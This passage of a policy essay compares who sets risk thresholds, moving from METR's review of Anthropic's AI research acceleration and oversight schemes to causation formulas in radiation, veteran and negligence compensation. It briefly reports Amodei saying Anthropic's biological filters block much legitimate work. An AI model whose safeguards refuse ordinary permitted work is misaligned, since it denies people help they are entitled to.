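METR had much better access for its next study, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

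From this evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, although it thought they might have crossed the early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, as Scripps News reported.

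When the evidence covers both sides of a threshold, the result depends heavily on who decides. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, so a company that preferred not to have crossed it could point to the lower part of the range, and a critic could point to the upper part. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, after reading the report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company seemed to have crossed already.

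Readers could not check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, adding to the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, because published methods for speeding up AI research could not be withdrawn. But the ACGIH's committee also asked readers to trust conclusions drawn from company evidence they couldn't see. METR at least described the important redactions and listed which evidence it could and could not discuss.

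Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic's policy requires one only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own decision about the threshold, which is the one that most needs checking, therefore helps determine whether a review is required. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. If it applies that conclusion to the models in its next report and redacts the report heavily, it will have to submit the report to at least one outside reviewer approved by the Trust. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family or romantic ties to its staff.

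Mowshowitz had objected to another ruling in the same period, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but argues that, after METR's findings, the company could not confidently place the model below the research threshold. He thinks Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he would like to know in advance what number would change the company's decision.

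### Evaluators inside the company

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), who covered the announcement for a Japanese news site. These terms are better than those for the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed.

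*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

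METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The October terms also address part of Gyges's complaint, since Anthropic gave up its veto over the risk analysis, but they do not address the point about authority. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors after a bad report.

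### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has gone further towards turning such promises into duties. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

A signatory must write down how it will decide whether each systemic risk it identifies is acceptable. It must use risk tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each tier must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, though the signatory may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached, so that the signatory always has a threshold ahead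 of it as its models improve. For other risks, the signatory can use a different criterion if tiers don't suit.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for gaps in its testing, safeguards that may work less well than expected and improvements in the model after the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The Code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

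None of these rules sets the level of acceptable risk. One developer could set its next biological tier at a model that helps a science graduate make a known agent, while another could set it at a model that helps a team of experts design a new agent. Both tiers describe capabilities that the developers could find ways to measure. The second developer's models might become much more dangerous before it has to respond, but it would not break a numerical limit, because the Code doesn't set one for acceptable risk.

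The second developer would still have to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, and several challenges might eventually show how much risk it will accept. For now, the developer proposes the threshold and the regulator has to explain what is wrong with it. OSHA's old policy on carcinogens instead put the burden of proof on industry.

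### The White House accord

The United States relies on voluntary promises at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying it out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

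The auditors are due a month before the January standards. Until the standards arrive, auditors can check whether a company follows its own policy, which would be useful. Anthropic already plans to commission such a review about once a year. But this kind of audit covers procedure, so an auditor could confirm that the right people signed the right documents without assessing whether the threshold was too lenient. The companies also hire the auditors. Public companies hire their accountants too, but those accountants work to standards their clients didn't write. Whether the new standards will be similarly independent depends on who drafts them and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

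### The case for developers

Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, decide whether each model is within that limit, and revise the rules. The best person for one of these tasks may be a poor choice for another.

Developers know their models best and can act quickly. OpenAI, for example, announced restrictions on Astra within a day of its August finding. Companies also sometimes accept losses for safety. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when its cybersecurity safeguards were stronger. He adds that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that competitors cite this in their sales pitches.

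Amodei believes that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for leaving thresholds to developers. If falling behind is bad for safety, a company can sincerely argue on safety grounds for relaxing any threshold that slows it down, while the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision.

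### Expert bodies and regulators

An expert body can judge the evidence and has no product to sell. METR noticed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the public report did not show, and a government department without specialists might have missed them. A body that worked with several developers could also compare their thresholds, which no single company can do.

Expertise in testing models does not give anyone the right to decide how much danger other people should accept. The ACGIH's experts made that choice for millions of workers who had not appointed them and mostly could not see their reasons. Expert bodies also depend on companies for evidence, so they may hesitate to say something that would lead companies to withdraw their access. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of that pressure, but it would not give the experts the right to decide for others.

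A regulator has authority that an expert body lacks, because it answers to elected politicians and can compel companies to hand over evidence. It can also bind every developer at once, which would ease Anthropic's worry about holding back alone. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block model releases.

Regulators are slow, however. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in less than five months. A regulator that had put the February wording into law would probably have kept enforcing it long after Anthropic had dropped it. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the tolerable level of harm into law, where it can stay for years, and leaving the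 tests and scores to guidance that an agency can update quickly.

Companies will also try to influence the law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would have overridden important parts of state law and, in his view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei agrees that Anthropic could have handled it better. Such lobbying is at least more visible than an unpublished letter to a committee, because legislators must debate a bill in public before it becomes law.

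### A role for the public

The public has the strongest claim to choose the tolerable level of risk, since that choice depends on values and the public bears the consequences. Britain moved partway toward this after the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Frank Layfield, concluded in 1987 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and recommended that the HSE publish what it considered tolerable. The HSE did so the next year, and the limits in its later three-band scheme developed from that document. Officials still chose the figures, but the public could now read them and object.

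Public judgments of risk can differ sharply from estimates of likely deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Experts had ranked risks largely by expected deaths, whereas other people also cared about whether a risk was involuntary, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic, so Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. Those concerns are legitimate reasons to demand a stricter limit, and all three apply to an engineered pandemic.

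Voters cannot judge whether a particular model has crossed the limit they chose. They would need the test results, many of which companies withhold, and enough expertise to interpret them. A referendum on Astra would have required voters to assess attacks on products that OpenAI could not safely name. No single country's electorate includes everyone at risk, either, because a pandemic or cyberattack that begins with an American model can do most of its damage abroad.

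## How cutoffs decide who is compensated

Regulators set exposure limits to prevent illness, while compensation officials have to decide whether an exposure decades earlier caused a claimant's illness. Medical tests rarely settle this, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other cancer of the same type. Officials therefore rely on the probability that the exposure caused the disease. Most of them must either pay a claim in full or refuse it, so they need a cutoff for that probability.

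### Doubling the risk

Suppose that 1,000 workers handle a chemical and 30 of them develop a certain cancer. Among 1,000 similar people who never handled it, 10 do. The relative risk is the rate in the exposed group divided by the rate in the other group, which here is 3. About 10 of the 30 workers would have developed the cancer anyway, so the chemical accounts for the other 20. Nobody can tell which 20, but a worker picked at random from the 30 has a 20 in 30 chance, or 67 per cent, of being one of them. If RR is the relative risk, the general formula is:

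probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a probability of causation of 33 per cent, 2 gives 50 per cent and 5 gives 80 per cent. In an American civil case, the person suing normally has to show that the claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. By this formula, an exposure that more than doubles the risk meets that standard.

A federal judge used this reasoning in 1982 in *Cook v. United States*, a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of rulings on the Schachtman Law blog, quotes the judge's holding that where vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was probably the cause of a vaccinated patient's illness. Because the judge compared patients who fell ill at similar times after vaccination, a patient's chance of winning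 depended partly on when the symptoms began.

Courts have disagreed ever since about how firm the rule is. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, report that some courts require a relative risk above 2, while others treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The flexible approach is easier to defend, because a claimant may differ from the people in the study. For example, suppose that 100 people would normally get a disease and that a chemical adds 60 cases. The relative risk is 1.6 and the probability of causation is 60 / 160, or 38 per cent. But if a gene causes half of the normal cases, and a test shows that the claimant doesn't carry it, those 50 cases can be excluded. The probability rises to 60 / 110, or 55 per cent, and the claimant should win.

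An average can also conceal large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an average relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The formula gives 80 per cent for the sensitive group and 9 per cent for the others. A court that knew only the average would calculate 33 per cent and reject every claim.

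Some diseases also need more than one cause. According to Green and colleagues, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 or more. Of every 50 lung cancers among smokers who worked with asbestos, about 40 would not have happened without the asbestos and 45 would not have happened without the smoking. Those figures add up to more than 50 because most of the cancers needed both. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) therefore recommends asking whether an exposure was "a cause" of a disease, never "the cause".

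### What the formula can miss

In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection. The formula counts the cases that an exposure adds, but it can miss people who would have become ill anyway and became ill sooner because of the exposure.

If 20 of 100 unexposed workers and 30 of 100 workers who handle a solvent develop a disease by the age of 80, the relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives 33 per cent. But if the solvent also brought the disease forward by ten years in the 20 exposed workers who would have developed it anyway, it contributed to all 30 cases. The true figure is then 100 per cent, although the number of cases is the same. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calls the ten added cases "excess" cases and all 30 "etiologic" cases, meaning that the exposure was one of their causes. Green and colleagues acknowledge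 that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, epidemiologists cannot distinguish new cases from cases that merely occurred earlier.

The difference matters in law because courts treat an exposure as a cause if the disease would otherwise have come later or not at all, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. It also affects how much a defendant should pay, since ten lost years of health deserve less compensation than a lifetime of illness. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the standard methods generally underestimate the share of cases an exposure helped to cause, by an unknown amount. *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) calls treating the estimated share as the true share one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and notes that the error appears in court precedents and legislation.

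Dawid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their example trial, 12 per cent of people with headaches recover without aspirin and 30 per cent recover with it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, then 18 of every 30 recoveries among people who take it are due to it, and the probability that it cured Ann is 60 per cent. But the trial would give the same totals if aspirin cured more people and prevented some others from recovering. At the extreme, all 30 recoveries would be due to aspirin. The data therefore show only that the probability is between 60 and 100 per cent, and even that range assumes that Ann resembles the people in the trial.

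The formula gives a minimum probability that an exposure was a cause. A relative risk above 2 can show that it probably was, but a relative risk of 1.8 shows only that the probability is at least 44 per cent.

Schachtman Law replies that such objections are "potentially true" but that the person making the claim still has to prove it. It argues that if there is real evidence that some people are more sensitive, or that a disease appears only after a delay, researchers can study the relevant group, and its relative risk will again be the best evidence available. This is a fair account of the burden of proof in an ordinary lawsuit, and it justifies a judge in ruling that a claimant with a relative risk of 1.8 has not proved the case. But it doesn't justify an expert in testifying that the exposure probably wasn't a cause. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme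 Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, makes the same distinction and recommends weighing the minimum alongside the other evidence. The reply is also weaker outside the courts, because a legislature that sets up a compensation scheme can put the burden of proof wherever it likes.

### Nuclear weapons workers

The US Congress moved much of that burden in 2000 by creating a compensation scheme for nuclear weapons workers. A worker whose cancer qualifies receives $150,000 and medical benefits. The law requires payment if radiation at work was "at least as likely as not" the cause, so exactly 50 per cent is enough. More importantly, officials apply that test to a deliberately high estimate of the probability. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) sets out the method, which Congress modeled on an earlier scheme for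 veterans who took part in nuclear tests.

The Department of Labor first checks that the person worked at a covered site and has cancer. It then sends most claims to NIOSH, which estimates how much radiation the worker received, a process called dose reconstruction. Records from the 1940s and 1950s are often incomplete, and NIOSH fills many of the gaps in the worker's favor. If it doesn't know the energy of the neutrons that struck a worker, it assumes the most harmful energy consistent with the evidence. If it can't tell whether a dose came all at once or gradually, it assumes all at once, which usually gives a higher probability that radiation caused the cancer. It also counts chest X-rays that the employer required, although some commenters argued that their medical benefit justified the risk.

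NIOSH may stop calculating a worker's dose if even worst-case assumptions could not bring it up to the level needed for payment, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. NIOSH must explain why it stopped in a draft report and go through the draft with the claimant in a closing interview.

The Department of Labor then enters the dose into a computer program along with the type of cancer, the worker's year of birth, the date of diagnosis and, for lung cancer, smoking history. The program calculates:

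probability of causation = radiation risk / (baseline risk + radiation risk)

This is the earlier formula in another form. If the baseline risk is 1 and radiation adds 0.8, the relative risk is 1.8 and both versions give 44 per cent.

Most of the program's risk estimates come from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who differ from American weapons workers in many ways. The program therefore repeats the calculation many times, varying the dose, the risk per unit of dose and other uncertain inputs within plausible ranges. Officials use the upper 99 per cent limit, a value higher than 99 per cent of the results, rather than a value from the middle. If that limit is 50 per cent or more, the Department of Labor recommends payment.

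Suppose that a worker's best estimate is a relative risk of 1.8, with an upper limit of 2.6:

best estimate: (1.8 − 1) / 1.8 = 44 per cent, no payment

upper limit: (2.6 − 1) / 2.6 = 62 per cent, payment

A court that applied the doubling rule to the best estimate would reject this claim, but the weapons workers' scheme pays it in full. Still, only between a quarter and a third of the claims that have gone through dose reconstruction have reached the 50 per cent needed for payment, mainly because most workers' recorded doses were small.

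### Who bears the uncertainty

An official could also use the lower end of the range. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a proposal that courts should find causation only if the lower 95 per cent confidence limit of the relative risk is above 2. The table shows how much the choice matters for four imaginary workers. For simplicity, it uses one plausible range for each worker, though the two methods define their limits differently.

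| Worker | Relative risk (plausible range) | Probability at the lower end | Best estimate | Probability at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.6) | 17% | 44% | 62% |
| B | 1.9 (1.85 to 1.95) | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| C | 2.5 (1.7 to 3.6) | 41% | 60% | 72% |
| D | 3.0 (2.2 to 4.0) | 55% | 67% | 75% |

With a cutoff of 50 per cent, only D receives money if officials use the lower end, C and D if they use the best estimate, and A, C and D if they use the upper end. The cutoff is the same in each case, so choosing where to put it is a separate decision from choosing who loses when the evidence is poor. Congress could have kept the best estimate and lowered the cutoff to 40 per cent, which would also have paid A. But it would have paid B too, and still not paid a worker whose best estimate was 30 per cent because half of the dose records were missing.

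B gets no compensation, even though the best estimate of B's risk is higher than A's, because scientists know B's risk more precisely. Several people who commented on the draft rules said this would unfairly favor workers with rare cancers, since researchers have less data on those cancers and the upper limit is therefore higher. The Department of Health and Human Services answered that the National Cancer Institute had grouped rare cancers into broader categories with better data. That reduces the advantage but can't remove it, because any test based on an upper limit is easier to pass when the risk is less certain. Better research can therefore lead to fewer payments. If a new study confirmed A's relative risk of 1.8 but narrowed the range to 1.7 to 1.9, later workers with the same dose and cancer would get nothing.

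The 99 per cent limit allows for doubt about the dose and the size of the risk, but it doesn't address Greenland's objection that the formula leaves out some of the cases that radiation helped to cause. A generous limit may make up for this in practice, but nobody knows by how much. CDC's *Public Docket for 42 CFR 81 (Probability of Causation)* lists Greenland among those who commented on the draft in October 2001, and the department kept the standard formula.

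Under any all-or-nothing cutoff, some people get too much and others too little. Among 100 workers identical to A, the formula implies that radiation caused at least 44 of the cancers. A scheme based on the best estimate would pay none of these workers, while the actual scheme would pay all 100 a total of $15 million, including up to 56 whose cancers had nothing to do with their work. Another option is to pay each worker 44 per cent of the full amount, or about $67,000. Some commenters proposed this, but the department replied that Congress had already fixed the benefits. A British scheme for nuclear workers pays partial sums, starting at a probability of 20 per cent and reaching the full amount at 50 per cent. Judge Richard Posner has argued for proportional damages in American lawsuits, but Green and colleagues reported in 2011 that no court had adopted them for toxic substances.

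Partial payment avoids having a single percentage point decide whether a worker receives $150,000. This is a problem in the American scheme because its computer program samples inputs at random, so two runs can give slightly different answers. NIOSH has a special procedure for results close to 50 per cent, and in August 2024 it was still examining how precise they are, according to CDC's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates*. But partial payment would also give less to workers whose cancers radiation caused, and officials would have to defend every percentage point rather than only those near the cutoff.

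None of these methods depends on whether the employer obeyed the exposure limit. Some commenters wanted the government to pay automatically any worker whose dose had exceeded the legal maximum, and others questioned payments to workers who had stayed below it. The department could do neither under the law. The two cutoffs are in fact a long way apart. Under the linear no-threshold model, 40 years at the 5-rem limit add about 10 percentage points to a baseline risk of about 20 per cent, so the probability of causation is roughly:

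10 / (20 + 10) = 33 per cent

This is a crude average over many types of cancer, and the figure for leukemia would be higher. But a worker could be exposed at the legal limit for a whole career, die of cancer and still not meet the doubling test. The radiation limit rightly protects workers against risks far smaller than a doubling, but a court that treated a doubling as the point where danger begins would badly underestimate the harm.

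### When the records are too poor

Dose reconstruction doesn't work with almost no exposure data. The law therefore created the Special Exposure Cohort, a list of groups of workers who don't need a dose estimate. Congress named some groups in the law, including workers at three uranium enrichment plants. Others can petition to join if NIOSH can't estimate their doses accurately enough and radiation may have endangered their health. To qualify for payment, a member must usually have at least 250 days of qualifying work and one of 22 specified cancers. The government then pays without calculating the probability that radiation caused the cancer.

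This approach places the burden of missing records on the government, which ran the weapons program and was in the best position to keep them. Requiring each worker to prove a dose would have rewarded the sites with the worst record-keeping. But the approach also means that two workers with the same dose and the same cancer can get different results because one plant kept good records and the other didn't. The worker from the plant with good records may have a 35 per cent probability of causation and receive nothing.

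The list of cancers creates another boundary. Prostate cancer is not on it, so a cohort member who develops it has to go back to dose reconstruction, using whatever part of the dose NIOSH can still estimate. That estimate will often be too low because NIOSH can't estimate the rest of the dose, which is also why colleagues with listed cancers didn't need an estimate. Lists also change as scientific opinion changes. In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services assigned a probability of zero to chronic lymphocytic leukemia, which most radiation researchers then thought radiation could not cause. It dropped that exclusion in 2012, so officials could then consider claims they would previously have rejected automatically.

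### Uranium miners and downwinders

Congress had already used a simpler approach in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The act offered $100,000 to uranium miners, $75,000 to participants in above-ground nuclear tests and $50,000 to "downwinders", who lived where fallout from the Nevada tests landed. Downwinders had to show that they had a listed disease and had lived in a listed area for long enough, but nobody estimated their doses.

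Miners faced a stricter test. They had to prove their radon exposure in working level months, a unit that combines the concentration of radon's radioactive products in the air with the time spent underground. To qualify, a non-smoker with lung cancer needed 200 working level months, while a smoker needed 300 or 500, depending on age at diagnosis.

Whether smokers should need more depends on how the two risks combine. Suppose that a smoker's baseline risk of lung cancer is 10 on a scale where a non-smoker's is 1. If radon triples both risks, the probability of causation is 67 per cent for each person. If radon instead adds 2 to both risks, the probability is still 2 / 3, or 67 per cent, for the non-smoker, but only 2 / 12, or 17 per cent, for the smoker. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, studies of miners suggest that the actual effect is between these cases, so its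 program for weapons workers gives smokers a somewhat lower probability.

In 2000 Congress cut the requirement to 40 working level months of radon exposure for both smokers and non-smokers. It also added mill workers and ore haulers, extended the scheme from five mining states to eleven, and made downwinders in more counties eligible. Two years later it let miners qualify by proving one year's work instead of their radon exposure, which is much harder to prove. A miner with lung cancer and 150 working level months of exposure would have received nothing in 1999 and $100,000 in 2001.

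The law still left out many people. It excluded miners who had started after 1971, when the government stopped buying uranium. Those miners were still exposed to radon, though the cutoff makes some sense if the payments are for harm the government was responsible for. The law also excluded people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. They lived outside the eligible area, and the qualifying period for downwinders began in January 1951, with the Nevada tests.

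The program had paid $2.6 billion to 41,000 claimants by the time it expired in 2024, Texas Public Radio reported, or about $63,000 each. Officials had approved roughly three-quarters of the claims they decided. Weapons workers pass the dose test far less often, though the two groups differ in their diseases and in how easily they could tell beforehand whether they qualified.

Congress revived and enlarged the program on 4 July 2025, as part of a tax and spending law that Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, reports passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. These are the main changes:

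| | Before 2025 | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium workers | Employed through 1971 | Employed through 1990 |
| Jobs covered | Miners, mill workers, ore transporters | Also core drillers and people who cleaned up mines and mills |
| Downwinders' area | Parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona | Adds New Mexico, Idaho, the rest of Utah and Mohave County, Arizona |
| Payment to downwinders | $50,000 | $100,000 |
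| People living near weapons waste | Not covered | Certain ZIP codes in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska |

Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) adds that miners can now claim for chronic kidney disease, and that people in New Mexico qualify if they have a listed disease and lived there for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. The Navajo Nation, many of whose members worked in the mines, had long campaigned for several of these changes. One of them, according to a letter from Navajo Nation (2025), lets people combine work at different mines or in different jobs. Without that rule, someone who spent eight months in a mine and eight in a mill would fall short of a year in either, despite 16 months of exposure.

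Politics drove these revisions more than new measurements of dose did. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that they would add $49.5 billion in budget authority from 2025 to 2029, about 19 times what the program had paid in its first 34 years. The downwinders' area still excludes Colorado and Montana, although Legis1, a legislative news service, lists both among the places with affected communities that the original law left out. Someone who lived in an eligible county for 11 months will usually get nothing, while a neighbor who lived there for 12 will get $100,000.

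The scheme also pays many people whom radiation did not harm. By the same rough rates, a downwinder who received 10 rem and later died of a solid cancer would have a probability of causation of 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2 per cent, which no court would accept as proof. Congress had another reason to pay, since the government had exposed these people without their agreement, and the 1990 Act contains an apology. A fixed payment also spares elderly claimants a long argument about doses that nobody measured.

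Congress also made claims succeed automatically if the Department of Justice fails to decide them within 12 months, according to Legis1, which reports that more than 23,000 people have claimed under the new category for weapons waste. Claimants must file by 31 December 2027, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, so a downwinder whose cancer appears in 2028 will be too late unless Congress extends the program again.

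### Herbicides and burn pits

Veterans' schemes rely on similar presumptions. During the Vietnam War, the American military sprayed Agent Orange and other herbicides over forests and crops, and few veterans could show how much had reached them. Under the Agent Orange Act of 1991, the Department of Veterans Affairs presumes that anyone who served in Vietnam between 9 January 1962 and 7 May 1975 was exposed. If a veteran has a disease on its list, the department also presumes that the herbicides caused the disease.

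The Act set a low standard for adding a disease to the list. The evidence for a link with herbicides had to be at least as strong as the evidence against one, but exposure did not have to double the risk of the disease. The department added type 2 diabetes in 2001. Diabetes is so common among older Americans that many of the veterans who qualify would probably have developed it anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

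The main dispute then became where Vietnam's boundary lay. From 2002, the department refused to apply the presumption to sailors who had served offshore and never set foot on land. A federal appeals court rejected that reading of the law in January 2019, and later that year Congress extended the presumption to sailors on ships within about 12 nautical miles of the coast. Throughout the dispute, there were hardly any exposure measurements from either side of the boundary.

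A newer case involves burn pits, where American bases in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere burned plastics, fuel, medical waste and other rubbish in the open. Troops nearby breathed the smoke. Until 2022 most veterans had to prove that the smoke had caused their illness, and the Department of Veterans Affairs turned down more than three-quarters of burn-pit claims between 2007 and 2020. Under the PACT Act of August 2022, the department instead presumes that service caused the illness if a veteran served in a listed country after a certain date and has one of more than 20 conditions, including several cancers and lung diseases.

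The herbicide and burn-pit presumptions both use time and place as a substitute for dose, but Congress created their lists differently. For herbicides, it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research regularly and left the department to add diseases in response. For burn pits, it wrote the first list into the law itself, after years of complaints that the department was waiting for evidence nobody had collected. Writing a list into law is faster when the science is thin, but the result follows the science less closely than a regularly reviewed list and depends more on which groups of patients have campaigned effectively.

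Veterans whom neither presumption covers, because their disease is unlisted or they served just outside the listed places and dates, can still file a claim. But they have to prove individually that their disease is linked to their service, without the exposure records whose absence led Congress to create the presumptions.

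## How thresholds count in liability cases

Most people who think a product or a chemical has harmed them can't claim from a special scheme, so they have to sue. In an American negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. Relative risks help in judging cause, but thresholds matter more in judging care, because a jury can compare what a company did with a limit written down beforehand.

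### Breaking a limit and obeying it

In many states, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. In *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), a Minnesota drugstore clerk sold a woman a deadly poison without the "poison" label that state law required. She took it without knowing what it was and died. The court held the store's owner liable without asking whether a careful shopkeeper would have labeled the bottle, because the legislature had already decided what care was required. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

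The law must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off the deck of a ship whose owner had broken a rule requiring pens. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the sheep's owner lost the case because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals. An AI developer that broke the law by reporting an incident late might have the same defense, because the delay would not have caused the injuries in the incident itself.

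Obeying a safety law is evidence of care, but it is usually not a full defense. A driver going 50 miles per hour on an icy road may be negligent even if the speed limit is 55. Regulators usually set minimum standards, and those standards go out of date, as many of OSHA's have. A jury may find a chemical manufacturer negligent for relying on an outdated standard if the company had read later research showing that the standard was too weak.

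### Injuries below the official limit

Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 inspectors found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and nobody ever established how it got there. She died in a car crash the following week. An autopsy showed less plutonium in her body than federal standards then allowed for workers.

Karen Silkwood's father sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate. In 1979 a jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out all but the $5,000 for her belongings. It held that workers' compensation covered her injuries and that punitive damages would interfere with federal control of nuclear safety. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that federal law did not bar punitive damages, and sent the case back. Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million in 1986 without admitting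 fault.

Since Congress changed the law on nuclear accidents in 1988, several appeals courts have treated the federal dose limits as the full extent of a nuclear plant's duty. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), a pipefitter blamed his cataracts on radiation at an Illinois plant. He lost, partly because his dose had been within the limits. The legal force of a limit therefore depends on whether legislators meant it as a minimum or as everything the law requires. If it is everything the law requires, people harmed by a legal dose have no claim, and the linear no-threshold model predicts that legal doses will harm some people.

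### Industry custom and company rules

A company also can't avoid liability just by showing that it did what its competitors did. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. Most tug companies did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

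Industry custom is still useful evidence of reasonable care. A developer that skipped a test every rival ran would have to explain why. But if all developers tested their models for only a day, and a week of testing would have revealed a serious danger, a court could find all of them negligent.

A company's own rules may be stricter than the law or industry custom. Courts generally let juries see such rules but do not treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a woman sued after slipping on a puddle at a store in Indiana, and the trial judge told the jury it could use Wal-Mart's employee manual as evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. She won $420,000. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and that treating this choice as the legal minimum would discourage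 companies from taking extra care.

Internal rules can hurt a company more as evidence of what it knew. In 1991, when there was no government limit, DuPont set itself a guideline of one part per billion for PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. It found more than that in a local water supply the same year and did not tell the people drinking it. Their lawyers later used the guideline against DuPont, which could hardly argue that nobody had considered a safe level when its own scientists had written one down. In 2017, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

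### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce

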